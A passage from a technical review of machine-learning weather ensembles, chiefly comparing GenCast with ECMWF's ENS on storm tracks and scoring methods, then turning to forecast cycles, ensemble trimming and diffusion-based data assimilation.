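REV = (400 − 160)/(400 − 20) = 0.63

The REV that Price and colleagues and Alet and colleagues publish is the highest over all possible probability thresholds. Suppose that preparing when even one member predicts the storm gives 18 hits, 82 false alarms and 2 misses, which lowers the cost to 140 and raises REV to 0.68. The published value would then be at least 0.68, but a user who trusted the probabilities and followed the 5 per cent rule would get 0.63. The maximum estimates what the ensemble could deliver after perfect recalibration, and the threshold is chosen on the same data used for scoring. The maximum can never fall below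 zero, because always preparing and never preparing are among the options, but a real user's REV can be negative. If the loss were only 2 instead of 20, the 80 preparations and 4 misses would cost 88, compared with 40 for ignoring the forecast.

The reference for track probabilities is also easy to beat. Price and colleagues use one average frequency for the whole globe, and at 1.5 storms per time step a one-degree cell contains a storm centre roughly once in 30,000 cases. An ensemble therefore gains value simply by predicting no tropical storms in places where they don't occur, such as Siberia. All competent models share this advantage, so it inflates their values more than it changes their ranking. Scoring by cell also counts a predicted centre just outside the right cell as a miss and a false alarm, the same as one 2,000 kilometres away, whereas the energy score distinguishes the two.

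### What counts as the truth

Ensembles are usually scored against a single analysis, and GenCast's test with identical starts suggested that this rewards too little spread at short lead times. Suppose an ensemble correctly represents an uncertainty of 30 kilometres in one coordinate at the starting time, with its members centred on the analysis. Its CRPS is about 7 kilometres, while an ensemble whose members all equal the analysis gets a better score of zero. The effect fades as forecast errors grow much larger than analysis errors.

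Best tracks are a more independent check on storm positions, but they have errors too. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, the average positions of the three physics-based ensembles were 26 to 38 kilometres from the best track at the start of the forecast. Part of that gap comes from the models' starting states, and part may come from errors in the best track.

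Price and colleagues score each model against its own kind of analysis, so GenCast and ENS are scored on different sets of storms. They argue that REV remains fair because its two reference costs change with the number of storms. That change adjusts for the number of storms but not for how hard they are to forecast, and the extra storms in the sharper operational analyses are probably mostly weak.

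### Which forecasts count

Models lose track of storms at different times, so a comparison can depend on how missing forecasts are treated. Suppose model A follows the storm in 60 easy cases with an average error of 150 kilometres and in 40 hard cases with an average error of 400, which gives 250 overall. Model B has the same average error on the easy cases but loses the storm in all the hard ones. If each model is scored on all the cases it followed, B looks better, with an average error of 150 kilometres against A's 250. If both are scored only on the cases they share, they tie at 150 kilometres, and B's 40 failures are still not counted.

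Alet and colleagues follow the NHC's practice of basing their main comparisons of track error on cases shared by the models being compared, and they require at least 30 per cent of an ensemble's members to have the storm. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that this strongly favours cautious systems, which miss many storms but predict a few very well, and asked for each model's hit rate. Alet and colleagues replied that their REV results include every storm in IBTrACS, so misses reduce a model's value. They declined to add hit rates because weather services do not run regional models for every storm, and a forecast that nobody ran would count as a miss. The reply is partly convincing, since REV does penalise misses, but it combines them with false alarms and position errors, so readers cannot tell how many storms a model missed.

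The 30 per cent rule also weakens the guarantee that comes with a proper score. Alet and colleagues note that their energy score compares the forecast with the truth only when the model gives the storm at least a 30 per cent probability of existing. The model therefore influences which cases are scored.

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that scores forecasts up to five days ahead, started at midnight and noon UTC, for storms that already exist. It treats IBTrACS positions as the truth. Storms from 2023 are reserved for testing, while those from 2017 to 2020 are recommended for training and those from 2021 and 2022 for tuning. Models are compared with two simple reference forecasts to measure how much skill they add. One keeps the storm moving at its present speed and direction, and the other applies the average past movement for that ocean basin and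 lead time.

TCBench's track CRPS is a fair energy score that measures distances over the Earth's surface:

CRPS_track = (1/M) Σₘ d(xₘ, y) − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σₘ Σₙ d(xₘ, xₙ)

The benchmark also tests calibration with a circle around the ensemble average. To set the radius, it measures each member's distance from the average of the other members and takes the distance within which 70 per cent of members fall. Including the member in its own average would pull the average towards it and make the circle too small. If the ensemble is well calibrated, the observed centre should fall inside the circle about 70 per cent of the time. A circle treats all directions alike, so it cannot reveal an ensemble with too much spread across the track and too little along it.

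Gomez and colleagues score each model on all the observed storms it managed to follow, because the size of a test using only storms that every model followed would be limited by the most restrictive model. The averages exclude misses, false alarms and times when a model's storm outlived the real one. They therefore cover different sets of storms, and a model may score well partly because it dropped the difficult ones. To interpret the averages, readers need the separate chart of how many cases each model covered, which shows that only AIFS covered more than half.

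TCBench also computes an ensemble's deterministic track error as the average error of its members, not the error of their average position, which puts ensembles at a disadvantage against single forecasts. Google's Weather Lab website supplies the tracks for GenCast and WeatherNext Cyclones, an international archive supplies those for the physics-based ensembles, and Gomez and colleagues ran the TempestExtremes tracker for the other learned models. Some of those models started from ERA5, while AIFS started from operational analyses. Differences in score therefore partly reflect the trackers and starting data.

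## GenCast against the physics-based ensemble

In December 2024 Price and colleagues published the final account of GenCast in *Nature* and presented it as the first learned model to clearly outperform ENS. Each system produced 50-member forecasts starting every 12 hours throughout 2019, the test year. Price and colleagues compared the systems' CRPS for 44 fields at 30 lead times, a total of 1,320 combinations. The fields were two wind components, temperature, humidity and the height of the pressure level at eight levels each, plus four surface variables. They excluded precipitation because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data.

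In the *Nature* version of the paper, GenCast scored significantly better than ENS on 97.2 per cent of the combinations of variable, level and lead time, and on 99.6 per cent of those beyond 36 hours. The 2023 preprint reported 97.4 and 99.8 per cent. In the preprint, each ensemble member started from the ERA5 analysis plus a perturbation, while in *Nature* all 50 members start from the same two ERA5 states.

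These percentages don't show the size of each win. The wins are also not independent, since a forecast that misplaces a warm air mass will be wrong about temperature and pressure height at several levels. The largest gains were between 10 and 30 per cent, often in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. The average of GenCast's members was significantly better on a smaller share of the combinations, 78 per cent.

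GenCast was about as well calibrated as ENS. Its spread-to-error ratio was typically just below 1, and its rank histograms tended to be flat.

### How much of the lead comes from diffusion

A learned ensemble can beat ENS because its network predicts the weather well or because diffusion represents the uncertainty well. Two baselines help separate these causes. In the preprint, Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast by perturbing its initial conditions. In the *Nature* paper, they replaced this baseline with GenCast-Perturbed, a version of GenCast's network without diffusion that also relies on perturbed initial conditions.

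The table gives the share of combinations on which each ensemble beat ENS, except that the figures for GenCast-Perturbed also include combinations where it was only competitive. The pooled scores use the average or maximum of a field over circular regions 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, so a forecast can score well even if it puts the right weather in slightly the wrong place.

| CRPS computed on | GenCast | GenCast-Perturbed | Perturbed GraphCast |
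|---|---|---|---|
| Single grid points | 97.2% | 82% | 27% |
| Regional averages | 98.1% | 86% | 23.9% |
| Regional maxima | 97.6% | 50% | 7.0% |

GenCast-Perturbed, which uses GenCast's network design without diffusion, matches or beats ENS on most single-point scores. Diffusion matters most for regional maxima, which, like a storm's core, depend on how sharp and spatially coherent the weather is. It also matters for calibration, because GenCast-Perturbed was consistently overconfident. GraphCast's poor result is partly due to its longer training sequences, which blur its forecasts further.

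### Storm tracks

Unlike the preprint, the *Nature* version tests mean track error, using only the named storms and lead times for which both systems have a mean track. Between one and four days ahead, GenCast had an advantage of about 12 hours, so its three-day forecast was roughly as accurate as a two-and-a-half-day forecast from ENS. Judging by the National Hurricane Center's recent Atlantic figures, a half-day advantage at that range reduces track error by about 30 kilometres. GenCast's advantage was statistically significant from 12 hours to three and a half days ahead.

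Google DeepMind (2024) illustrated its announcement with Typhoon Hagibis. This was a fair choice because GenCast's mean track error for Hagibis was typical, at the 55th percentile for 2019.

The best-known figures for track probabilities come from the preprint. At a cost/loss ratio of 0.01, where being caught unprepared costs 100 times as much as preparing, GenCast's relative economic value (REV) was higher than that of ENS by 11 per cent at one day, 38 per cent at three days and 106 per cent at five days. These figures describe the earlier forecasts, which used perturbed initial conditions, and the *Nature* version does not repeat them. In that version, GenCast still had the higher REV at every cost/loss ratio where either system was useful, and the improvement was significant in almost all cases up to seven days ahead.

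The growth in GenCast's advantage over ENS from 11 to 106 per cent should be interpreted carefully, because both percentages compare values that shrink with lead time. If ENS delivered a tenth of the savings of a perfect forecast at five days, GenCast would deliver about a fifth. The published relative economic value (REV) is also a maximum over all thresholds, so it does not penalise poor calibration.

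A 50-member ensemble is also barely large enough for a cost/loss ratio of 0.01. Its smallest nonzero probability is 2 per cent, so someone following the 1 per cent rule must prepare whenever a single member brings the storm to the cell. If the true chance is 1 per cent, all 50 members will miss the cell about 61 per cent of the time. This affects both systems equally, but it makes the comparison depend on a few outlying tracks.

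### Was the test fair?

GenCast and ENS started from different data. GenCast used ERA5, which ECMWF makes with a system that was operational in 2016, while ENS used the analyses of 2019. ENS's analyses included observations made as late as three to five hours after the starting time. ERA5's states at 00 and 12 UTC include observations from up to nine hours later, so Price and colleagues started GenCast only at 06 and 18 UTC, when the limit is three hours. This leaves ENS with up to two more hours of observations. Sea surface temperature is an exception because ERA5 updates it only once a day, but it changes too slowly to matter much.

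The GenCast runs started at 06 and 18 UTC, but the public archive lacks ENS forecasts from those times, so Price and colleagues used the 00 and 12 UTC runs. To compare storm positions, they averaged the errors of the ENS runs started six hours before and six hours after each GenCast run. Over a year, this should give neither model much advantage, but it can matter for a single storm. One ENS run predicted Hurricane Dorian's turn north along the United States coast much better than one started 12 hours earlier.

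Scoring each system against its own kind of analysis probably favours GenCast, because its reference, ERA5, is smoother. As a check, Price and colleagues rescored both systems' track probabilities against the operational analyses. GenCast's lead shrank, especially at one day, but remained significant at small cost/loss ratios three to five days ahead. This second test is biased against GenCast, because the model was trained to reproduce ERA5 and the storm tracker had to join ten days of sharper operational analyses to GenCast's smoother forecasts. GenCast's real advantage for 2019 therefore probably lies between the two results.

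Scoring against a single analysis also penalises ENS at short lead times because its members start from different states, whereas the final GenCast starts all its members from the same one. Price and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not correct for it. The headline result does not depend on it, since GenCast beat ENS in a larger share of comparisons beyond 36 hours than at shorter lead times.

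Tracking ENS's storms at GenCast's 12-hour steps may also slightly favour GenCast, because the tracker normally benefits from ENS's six-hour steps.

In 2019 the two systems had similar grid spacing, about 18 kilometres for ENS and 28 for GenCast. ENS has since halved its spacing, so GenCast's lead over the 2019 version overstates its lead over the current one. The comparison also used raw forecasts from both systems, and statistical correction might help one more than the other.

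Testing on a single year, 2019, makes the comparison less certain but doesn't bias it in a known direction. The design was fixed beforehand, which guarded against tuning to the test, but resampling the 2019 forecasts cannot show how the systems would compare in a year with different weather patterns. The number of storms was also small, so although GenCast had a lower mean track error at lead times up to about four days, the difference was not statistically significant after three and a half.

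### The operational comparison for 2023

Google DeepMind later repeated the comparison of weather fields under conditions closer to daily forecasting, in an appendix to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper that introduced GenCast's successor. It tested WeatherNext Gen, a version of GenCast further trained on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 through 2022. Both systems' forecasts started at midnight and noon UTC in 2023 and were scored against the operational analyses, which removes most of the mismatches in starting data and reference.

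| Period in 2023 | ENS grid | Combinations where GenCast was better | Average improvement in CRPS | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 June | 18 km | 97.0% | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| After 27 June | 9 km | 95.0% | 3.7% | 15.2% |
| Whole year | both | 96.5% | 4.7% | 16.6% |

GenCast's lead over ENS shrank by about a third after the upgrade. Some of the drop may be seasonal, because the table compares the first half of one year with the second half. All forecasts were also put on a 0.25-degree grid for scoring, which averages away some of the detail that the finer ENS grid adds.

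GenCast did worse relative to ENS at short lead times in 2023 than in 2019, when some of its largest gains were at those lead times. A plausible explanation is that scoring against ERA5 had made its short-range forecasts look better than they were. The operational version was also slightly less well calibrated than the original, which could have contributed.

The company that developed the model also ran this test. The comparison with ENS covers only weather fields, so the evidence that GenCast predicts storm tracks better than ENS still comes mainly from 2019 data. ECMWF has upgraded ENS since 2023.

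### Tests by other groups

Outside researchers have mostly examined how sharp GenCast's fields are and how its errors grow. Those results do not show whether it forecasts storm tracks better than ENS.

Two studies of storms from 2023 include tracks from both GenCast and ENS. The headline figures of Hu and colleagues are averages over all the systems they compared with their own, so they do not show whether GenCast or ENS performed better.

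In the public benchmark TCBench, a difference in average track error could come from the weather model, the tracker or the selection of storms. Neither study is enough to confirm or refute the 12-hour advantage. Doing so would require a test on a recent season that uses one tracker, six-hour steps for ENS and the same storms for both systems.

### What a forecast costs

GenCast takes eight minutes on one TPUv5 chip to generate a single 15-day ensemble member, so 50 members take six hours and 40 minutes on one chip. Some press coverage, including 9to5Google's when Google announced the model, has given eight minutes as the time for a whole ensemble.

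Training GenCast took about 3,840 chip-hours, as much compute as generating about 576 ensembles of 50 members. A service that ran two ensembles a day would use that much compute on forecasting in a little over nine months. The training figure covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to the design or the later training on operational analyses.

ENS needs no comparable initial training, but every forecast needs a supercomputer. An ENS member takes 2,880 time steps, while a GenCast member takes 1,170 network passes on a much coarser grid. No energy figures have been published for the two systems. ECMWF estimates that its own learned ensemble reduces energy use a thousandfold, but this is only a rough guide to GenCast's saving, which is probably smaller because ECMWF's model needs only one network pass per step.

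Diffusion models need more compute than other learned models because they make several network passes per forecast step. Price and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains a second network to reach the same result in fewer passes. GenCast's successor needs one pass per step and produces an ensemble member about eight times faster, although it is larger and takes twice as many steps.

Because GenCast members take little compute, they could be most useful for estimating the low probabilities that matter in storm planning. A thousand members would take about 133 chip-hours. If a storm had a 1 per cent chance of reaching a grid cell, about ten of the thousand would be expected to show it there, whereas an ensemble of 50 would usually have no member that did. However, adding members reduces only the sampling error and cannot correct a model whose tracks are wrong.

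The cost comparison also leaves out the physics-based analysis from which every GenCast forecast starts. A weather service that replaced ENS with GenCast would save the cost of the 15-day ensemble run but would still have to pay for observations, data assimilation and the short physics-based forecasts that assimilation requires.

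## Starting again from each new analysis

When new observations arrive, forecast centres use data assimilation to produce a new analysis and run a new ensemble from it, rather than correcting yesterday's tracks. ECMWF and Google DeepMind's operational systems do this every six hours, and GenCast's published tests did it every 12. GenCast draws new noise for each run, so member 7 of the noon ensemble does not continue member 7 of the morning one, and forecasters can compare the two ensembles only as groups.

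### One forecast cycle

The table shows how the cycle with a nominal time of noon UTC would run for a storm that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) is watching.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00–15:00 | Satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations make the observations for the noon analysis |
| 15:00 | The NHC issues an official forecast without the noon analysis |
| About 18:00 | ECMWF publishes the noon analysis |
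| 18:00–18:20 | A learned ensemble runs from it |
| 18:30 | Cut-off for guidance that forecasters can use in the next cycle |
| 21:00 | The NHC issues its next official forecast |

Satellites supply most of the data over the oceans. Aircraft also release dropsondes, small instrument packages that measure pressure, temperature, humidity and wind as they fall by parachute. The analysis that starts the forecast uses a shorter observation period than the 12-hour window of ECMWF's full assimilation, because waiting for late data would delay the forecast. A later, fuller analysis supplies the background for a subsequent cycle.

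The delay depends on when an observation is made. A dropsonde released at 14:30 can influence the 21:00 forecast through the noon analysis. One released at 15:30 goes into the 18:00 analysis, which first affects the official forecast at 03:00, eleven and a half hours after the drop. Forecasters see the measurement itself much sooner and can use it to locate the storm.

The newest global analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). Running a learned model adds little to this delay. Alet and colleagues report that WeatherNext Cyclones needs about a minute per member on one chip, and their reply to referees gives about 20 minutes for 1,000 members on 256 chips. ENS takes longer and misses the 18:30 cut-off, so forecasters usually work with an ENS run that started 12 hours, rather than six, before the current cycle.

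### Typhoon Hagibis at seven, five, three and one days

Price and colleagues show four GenCast ensembles for Typhoon Hagibis, started on 5, 7, 9 and 11 October 2019. All four end at 06:00 UTC on 12 October, about four hours before the storm reached Japan. The tracks varied widely in the first ensemble and less in later ones, and the last ensemble left little doubt about where or when the storm would make landfall.

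These forecasts started from ERA5 and did not account for the delay in receiving data. In real-time use, the analysis for 06:00 on 11 October would have arrived at about noon, so the "one-day" forecast would have given about 18 hours' notice of the final positions.

Each later run had both newer observations and a shorter lead time, so the Hagibis sequence cannot show how much each contributed. The simple error model from earlier, in which errors double every two days, can separate the two causes. The table gives the spread on the final day in the same units as before.

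| Start of run | New analysis at each start | New analysis with half the starting error variance | No new observations after the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before | 20.8 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| 5 days before | 10.3 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| 3 days before | 5.0 | 4.6 | 20.8 |
| 1 day before | 2.1 | 1.8 | 20.8 |

The last column describes a centre that restarts the model from the old members' own predicted states. This shortens the lead time, but the members continue along the same paths, so the spread on the final day stays the same. A shorter lead time helps only if observations have first made the predicted state more accurate. Once they have, lead time matters much more than further improvements in the analysis. Halving the variance of the starting error narrows the spread by about 8 per cent at three days or more and by 12 per cent at one day.

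The model treats all starting errors alike, so it probably understates the value of well-placed observations. Dropsondes in the steering flow could remove the errors that grow fastest. Running the same model from the same time with and without those observations would test this directly.

### Why successive ensembles jump

Suppose half the members of an ensemble put a storm 200 kilometres left of its current heading and half put it 200 kilometres right. The next analysis shows a weaker subtropical high, and 90 per cent of the new members go right. The average position moves 160 kilometres to the right in one cycle. Both ensembles can be sound, because the new observations have removed most of the uncertainty about which way the storm will go.

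If the forecasts are calibrated, the old spread limits how far the average should move. Over many such cases,

old spread² = average of new spread² + average of (shift in the mean)²

In the example, the old spread is 200 kilometres, the new spread is 120 and the shift is 160, which fits the formula because 200² = 120² + 160². If an ensemble narrows from one run to the next but its average never moves, the old ensemble was too wide. If the average regularly moves further than the formula allows, the old ensemble was too narrow.

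Track probabilities follow a similar rule. Let p₁ be the probability in one run and p₂ the probability for the same event in the next. If both make full use of the data available when they start, then

E[p₂ | data at the first run] = p₁

If a port's probability is 24 per cent today, it might have a one-in-four chance of rising to 60 per cent tomorrow and a three-in-four chance of falling to 12, which averages 24. A calibrated forecast can change by large amounts between runs, as long as the changes are not predictable. If increases tend to follow increases, the system reacts too slowly to new data. If increases tend to reverse in the next run, it overreacts. One storm is not enough to show either fault, because a few revisions in the same direction can easily occur by chance.

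Some jumps in the forecast probability do not reflect any change in the weather. Even if the true probability stays at 24 per cent, two independent 50-member ensembles typically differ by eight or nine percentage points. The final version of GenCast also starts all members from a single analysis, so an error in that analysis affects every member, and the whole ensemble can shift when the next analysis corrects it. GenCast's sampling noise represents only part of the uncertainty in the analysis.

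### Shifting a late run

A model run that arrives after the forecaster's deadline is called late. The National Hurricane Center turns late runs into early ones by shifting them to the storm's latest observed position. For a forecast made at noon from the 06:00 run, the calculation is

early position at lead time τ = late position at lead time τ + 6 hours + (observed position at noon − late position at 6 hours)

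If the 06:00 run placed the storm 40 kilometres too far west at noon, every later position moves 40 kilometres east. Forecasters call the shifted forecast an interpolated model. The University at Albany's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the usual naming scheme, in which a final "I" in the model's short name marks a run six hours old and a final "2" marks one 12 hours old.

Shifting removes the known position error without recalculating the weather. A storm 40 kilometres further east may meet different winds, but the shifted track keeps its old shape. Shifting each ensemble member separately also makes all the tracks start from one point. This removes the position spread that had built up by then but keeps the differences in the members' surrounding winds.

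Alet and colleagues applied such a shift to WeatherNext Cyclones and first called it "earlification". They tested it on forecasts started six hours before the current cycle, which they corrected with TCVitals, the real-time record of observed storm positions and strengths. One referee wanted the procedure explained earlier in the paper, as a way of dealing with delivery delays, while another thought the paragraph about it unnecessary in the main text. A third called the term "slightly obtuse", could not find it in earlier work, and asked for a diagram of what the observations change. One of the reports also objected that the system does no true data assimilation.

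Alet and colleagues replied that the procedure is standard practice at the NHC and other centres. They added a diagram, moved most of the detail out of the main text, and adopted the usual name, interpolation. They also agreed that the correction is not full data assimilation. The reply is sound on the main point, because the correction changes the storm forecast after the run and leaves the atmospheric analysis unchanged.

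The tests also assumed that ENS arrives six hours late, which favours ENS because forecasters usually face a 12-hour delay. In the NHC's recent Atlantic record, track error grows by about 72 kilometres between the third and fourth days, so six more hours of delay would add roughly 18 kilometres at that range. A smaller mismatch favours WeatherNext Cyclones. In the historical tests, its storm tracker started from best-track positions, which forecasters do not have in real time, whereas the live tracker starts from TCVitals.

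Comparisons between models can go wrong if they mix early and late versions, because a late run has a newer starting state but was not available when forecasters had to decide. For this reason, *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) treats the two versions of the US hurricane model HAFS as separate products.

### Weighting and dropping members

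A new position report can also change how much each existing member counts, without another model run. If dₖ is the distance between member k and the observed storm, and s is the typical error expected at that time, a standard choice of weight is

wₖ ∝ exp(−dₖ²/2s²)

With s = 50 kilometres, members that miss by 0, 50 and 100 kilometres receive relative weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. The forecaster then computes track probabilities from the weights instead of by counting members. However, weighting reduces the effective size of the ensemble. These three members carry about as much information as 2.2 equally weighted ones, and a 50-member ensemble can shrink to the equivalent of a handful if most members are far off. Learned ensembles that take little compute to run and have a thousand members would be less affected.

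The simpler alternative is to drop the worst members. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* compares six ways of correcting an ensemble's average track. It covers 138 storms from 2016 to 2024 and 1,181 forecasts from the American, British and ECMWF physics-based ensembles. The table gives the reduction in track error relative to the average of all members; negative values mean a larger error.

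| Method | Procedure | Up to 48 hours | 54–96 hours | 102–144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lead-error trimming | Drops the 20% of members with the largest position error at 24 hours | 11.3% (from 30 hours) | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Dynamic trimming | Drops the 20% of members farthest from the rest over the whole forecast | 8.0% | 13.4% | 16.1% |
| Historical trimming | Drops the 20% of members with the worst record in other storms | −0.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
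| Clustering | Groups similar tracks and drops groups with under 20% of members | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Convolutional neural network | Predicts a new track from the members' positions | 0.2% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Gradient boosted trees | Predict a correction to the average position | −12.8% | 23.4% | 8.8% |

Only short-lead-error trimming uses a new observation. It improved 65 to 69 per cent of the forecasts, depending on the ensemble, but the gain shrank at longer lead times. A member can have the storm in the right place after one day and still have the wrong steering flow on the fourth day.

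Trimming the ensemble also has to be weighed against using a newer run. The percentages and distances in the study imply average errors of about 167, 351 and 595 kilometres in the three ranges, an increase of roughly 120 kilometres per day. By the time the 24-hour position is known, forecasters could have an ensemble started up to 18 hours later than the original one, which at that rate would reduce the error by about 90 kilometres. Dropping members reduced the error by 19 kilometres in the middle range. Trimming after six hours would be more useful while forecasters wait for a newer run, but by then the members have barely separated and the observed position has errors too. The study used best-track positions, so live results would probably be somewhat worse.

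Dynamic trimming can be applied as soon as the ensemble is available. It scores each member by its distance from the ensemble's median and average tracks, with extra weight on days three to six. Error fell by 21.5 per cent in the third of cases with the widest spread and hardly changed in the rest. The benchmark was the largest possible improvement from dropping 20 per cent of members with hindsight. From 72 to 144 hours, dynamic trimming achieved 79 per cent of that improvement for the American ensemble, 67 per cent for the British and 60 per cent for ECMWF's.

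Dropping the most distant members improves the average track but can make the probabilities worse. If eight of 50 members take a storm to a port and the other 42 stay out at sea, dropping the ten most distant members could remove all eight, reducing the port's probability from 16 per cent to zero. The study therefore recommends showing the trimmed average as an extra track and keeping every member for probabilities.

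Historical trimming makes little sense for GenCast, whose members are interchangeable random draws. Boosted trees had the largest gain in the middle range but made 59 to 68 per cent of forecasts worse, so their average gain came from large improvements in a minority of cases. All six results come from storms that reached Category 4 or 5, which forecasters cannot identify in advance, and none of the ensembles came from a learned model.

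The wait for a new analysis limits how often a learned ensemble is worth rerunning. WeatherNext 3 shortens that wait by giving the network recent satellite images along with the latest analysis, so it can produce a new forecast every hour.

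## Conditioning a diffusion model on observations directly

A diffusion model could also use observations directly, without waiting for a weather service to finish its analysis. It already generates plausible states of the atmosphere, so the remaining task is to generate only those that fit the measurements.

One approach is to train a network that takes the observations as input. This requires many pairs of states and observations, and the network must be retrained whenever an instrument fails or a new one is added. Guided sampling avoids retraining by leaving the trained denoiser unchanged and adding a term to each denoising step that pulls the sample towards the measurements. Rozet and Louppe (2023), in *Score-based Data Assimilation*, developed this method for sequences of states.

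### Splitting the score

Let x be the clean state, z its noisy version at noise level σ, and y the observations. Bayes' rule gives

p(z | y) = p(z) · p(y | z) / p(y)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Taking the slope with respect to z then removes p(y), which does not depend on z:

∇ log p(z | y) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(y | z)

The first term on the right is the score that the model has already learned, (D(z; σ) − z)/σ². The second term, the likelihood score, points towards noisy states that make the measurements more probable. The sampler's equation becomes

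dz/dσ = (z − D(z; σ))/σ − σ ∇ log p(y | z)

In GenCast every probability also depends on the two previous states, and the split works in the same way.

The likelihood score is difficult to compute because, as *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026) explains, observations constrain the clean state and not the noisy one. Calculating p(y | z) means averaging over every clean state that could lie behind z:

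p(y | z) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | z) dx

The factor p(y | x) is simple because most methods assume, as ECMWF's assimilation does, that y equals H(x) plus a Gaussian error with covariance R, where H converts a state into the observed quantities. The factor p(x | z) has no formula. This is not a problem at σ = 0, where z equals x, but at high noise almost any weather state could have produced z, and the denoiser gives only the average of the possible states.

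The standard approximation, diffusion posterior sampling, puts that average in place of the whole range:

∇ log p(y | z) ≈ −½ ∇ [ (y − H(D))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(D)) ]

The bracket has the same form as the observation penalty in ECMWF's cost function, but it applies to the denoiser's estimate D. The computer finds the slope by differentiating through the denoiser. *Generative AI for weather data assimilation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing guidance methods as memory-intensive and unstable.

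Rozet and Louppe trace the instability to the missing spread of p(x | z). The approximation treats a vague estimate as certain, so it pulls too hard when the noise is high. A common remedy replaces R with a fixed matrix and rescales the pull, which introduces a large error of its own. Rozet and Louppe instead widen the assumed observation error as the noise increases:

p(y | z) ≈ N( H(D), R + σ² A Γ Aᵀ )

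N(m, C) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance C, and A is the linear version of H. The matrix Γ sets how much of the noise remains as uncertainty about the clean state. In most of the experiments, Γ is fixed at 0.01 in every direction.

### One storm and one observation

Suppose a short forecast puts a storm's centre at 0 kilometres along some line, with a standard deviation of 100 kilometres. An observation then puts it at 60 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 50. The cost function for the true position x is

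J(x) = ½ x²/100² + ½ (x − 60)²/50²

and the posterior, meaning the distribution of x after the observation, is proportional to e^(−J). The inverse variances add:

1/100² + 1/50² = 1/2,000

The posterior standard deviation is therefore √2,000, or about 45 kilometres, and the mean is 2,000 × 60/50² = 48 kilometres. A variational method such as 4D-Var returns the position that minimises J, which is 48 kilometres. A diffusion sampler should return many positions with a mean of 48 kilometres and a standard deviation of about 45.

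For this forecast the ideal denoiser and the variance V that remains around its estimate are

D = z · 100²/(100² + σ²), V = 100² σ²/(100² + σ²)

and the exact likelihood score is

100²/(100² + σ²) · (60 − D)/(50² + V)

The standard approximation leaves out V. The table shows how much this exaggerates the pull towards the observation.

| Noise level σ | Uncertainty left around the estimate (√V) | Approximate pull ÷ exact pull |
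|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 100 km | 5.0 |
| 300 km | 95 km | 4.6 |
| 100 km | 71 km | 3.0 |
| 30 km | 29 km | 1.3 |
| 10 km | 10 km | 1.04 |

The excess pull at high noise affects the final samples. Solving the sampler's equation from a very high noise level down to zero gives these results:

| Variance used for the estimate | Mean of samples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| V (exact) | 48 km | 45 km |
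| Zero (standard approximation) | 77 km | 14 km |
| σ² | 31 km | 57 km |

With the standard approximation, the samples overshoot the observation and are so close together that the correct mean lies about two standard deviations away. An ensemble started from them would be wrong, with too little spread to reflect its error. The last row uses a simpler variance from earlier work, which is accurate only when the forecast's uncertainty is much larger than the noise. Here it pulls the samples too weakly toward the observation.

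Rozet and Louppe reduce such errors with Langevin steps, which move the sample slightly along the score and add a little fresh noise. In the storm example, the standard approximation is nearly exact at low noise, so enough of these steps near the end of sampling would bring the samples back towards the right mean and spread. Each step requires running the network again.

V is a single number in one dimension, but for a global state it is a matrix with millions of rows, which is too large to store in practice. More recent methods estimate its effect from the slope of the denoiser and solve a linear system at every denoising step.

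### Climate or forecast as the starting point

The example assumed a forecast with an error of 100 kilometres, but a diffusion model trained on decades of separate weather states has no such forecast. Its prior, the distribution it represents before any observations, is the climate. *Using Diffusion Models to do Data Assimilation* (Hodyss and Morzfeld, 2025) contrasts this climatological prior with the cycling prior of conventional ensemble assimilation, in which each forecast carries forward information from earlier observations. In a simple linear system that can be analysed exactly, the cycling prior gave the smallest errors. To represent it, a diffusion model would need retraining at every cycle, which takes a lot of computation.

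In the storm example, suppose the climatological prior for the storm's position has a standard deviation of 1,000 kilometres. If the observation is accurate to 50 kilometres, the posterior standard deviation is 50 kilometres, compared with 45 under the forecast prior. If the observation is accurate only to 200 kilometres, the posterior standard deviation is 196 kilometres, compared with 89. Forecast information is therefore most valuable where measurements are poor, as they often are over the open ocean.

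*DiffDA* (Huang, Gianinazzi and colleagues, 2024), a global system, turns the GraphCast forecasting network into a denoiser and brings in earlier information by giving it a 48-hour forecast as an extra input. At every denoising step, it overwrites the sample near each observation with the measured value plus the amount of noise appropriate to that step, rather than using a likelihood score. Overwriting only the observed grid points worked poorly because the rest of the field barely responded, so the final version interpolates the observations to nearby points and blends them in gradually.

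The GAP system, described by Yang, Nai and colleagues (2025) in *Generative assimilation and prediction for weather and climate*, starts from a six-hour forecast made by a separate network. GAP adds a chosen amount of noise to the forecast and then removes the noise with a diffusion model of the climate, while a likelihood score pulls the sample towards the new observations. The more noise GAP adds, the less the result keeps of the forecast and the more it reflects the climate. Hodyss and Morzfeld caution that supplying a forecast in this kind of way is not equivalent to using a true cycling prior.

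Appa (Andry, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) denoises 25 hourly states together and joins overlapping windows into longer sequences, so observations from earlier hours can directly influence later states. To keep the computation manageable, it works on compressed states, as LaDCast does, but shrinks them 450-fold.

GenCast already supplies the probability of the next state given the past, so it can serve as the forecast step of an assimilation system without further training. Savary, Rozet and Louppe (2025), in *Training-Free Data Assimilation with GenCast*, did this with a particle filter, a method that carries many possible states forward and favours those that agree with the data. Each 12-hour cycle runs as follows:

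1. One call to the denoiser estimates the average next state for each of 256 members.
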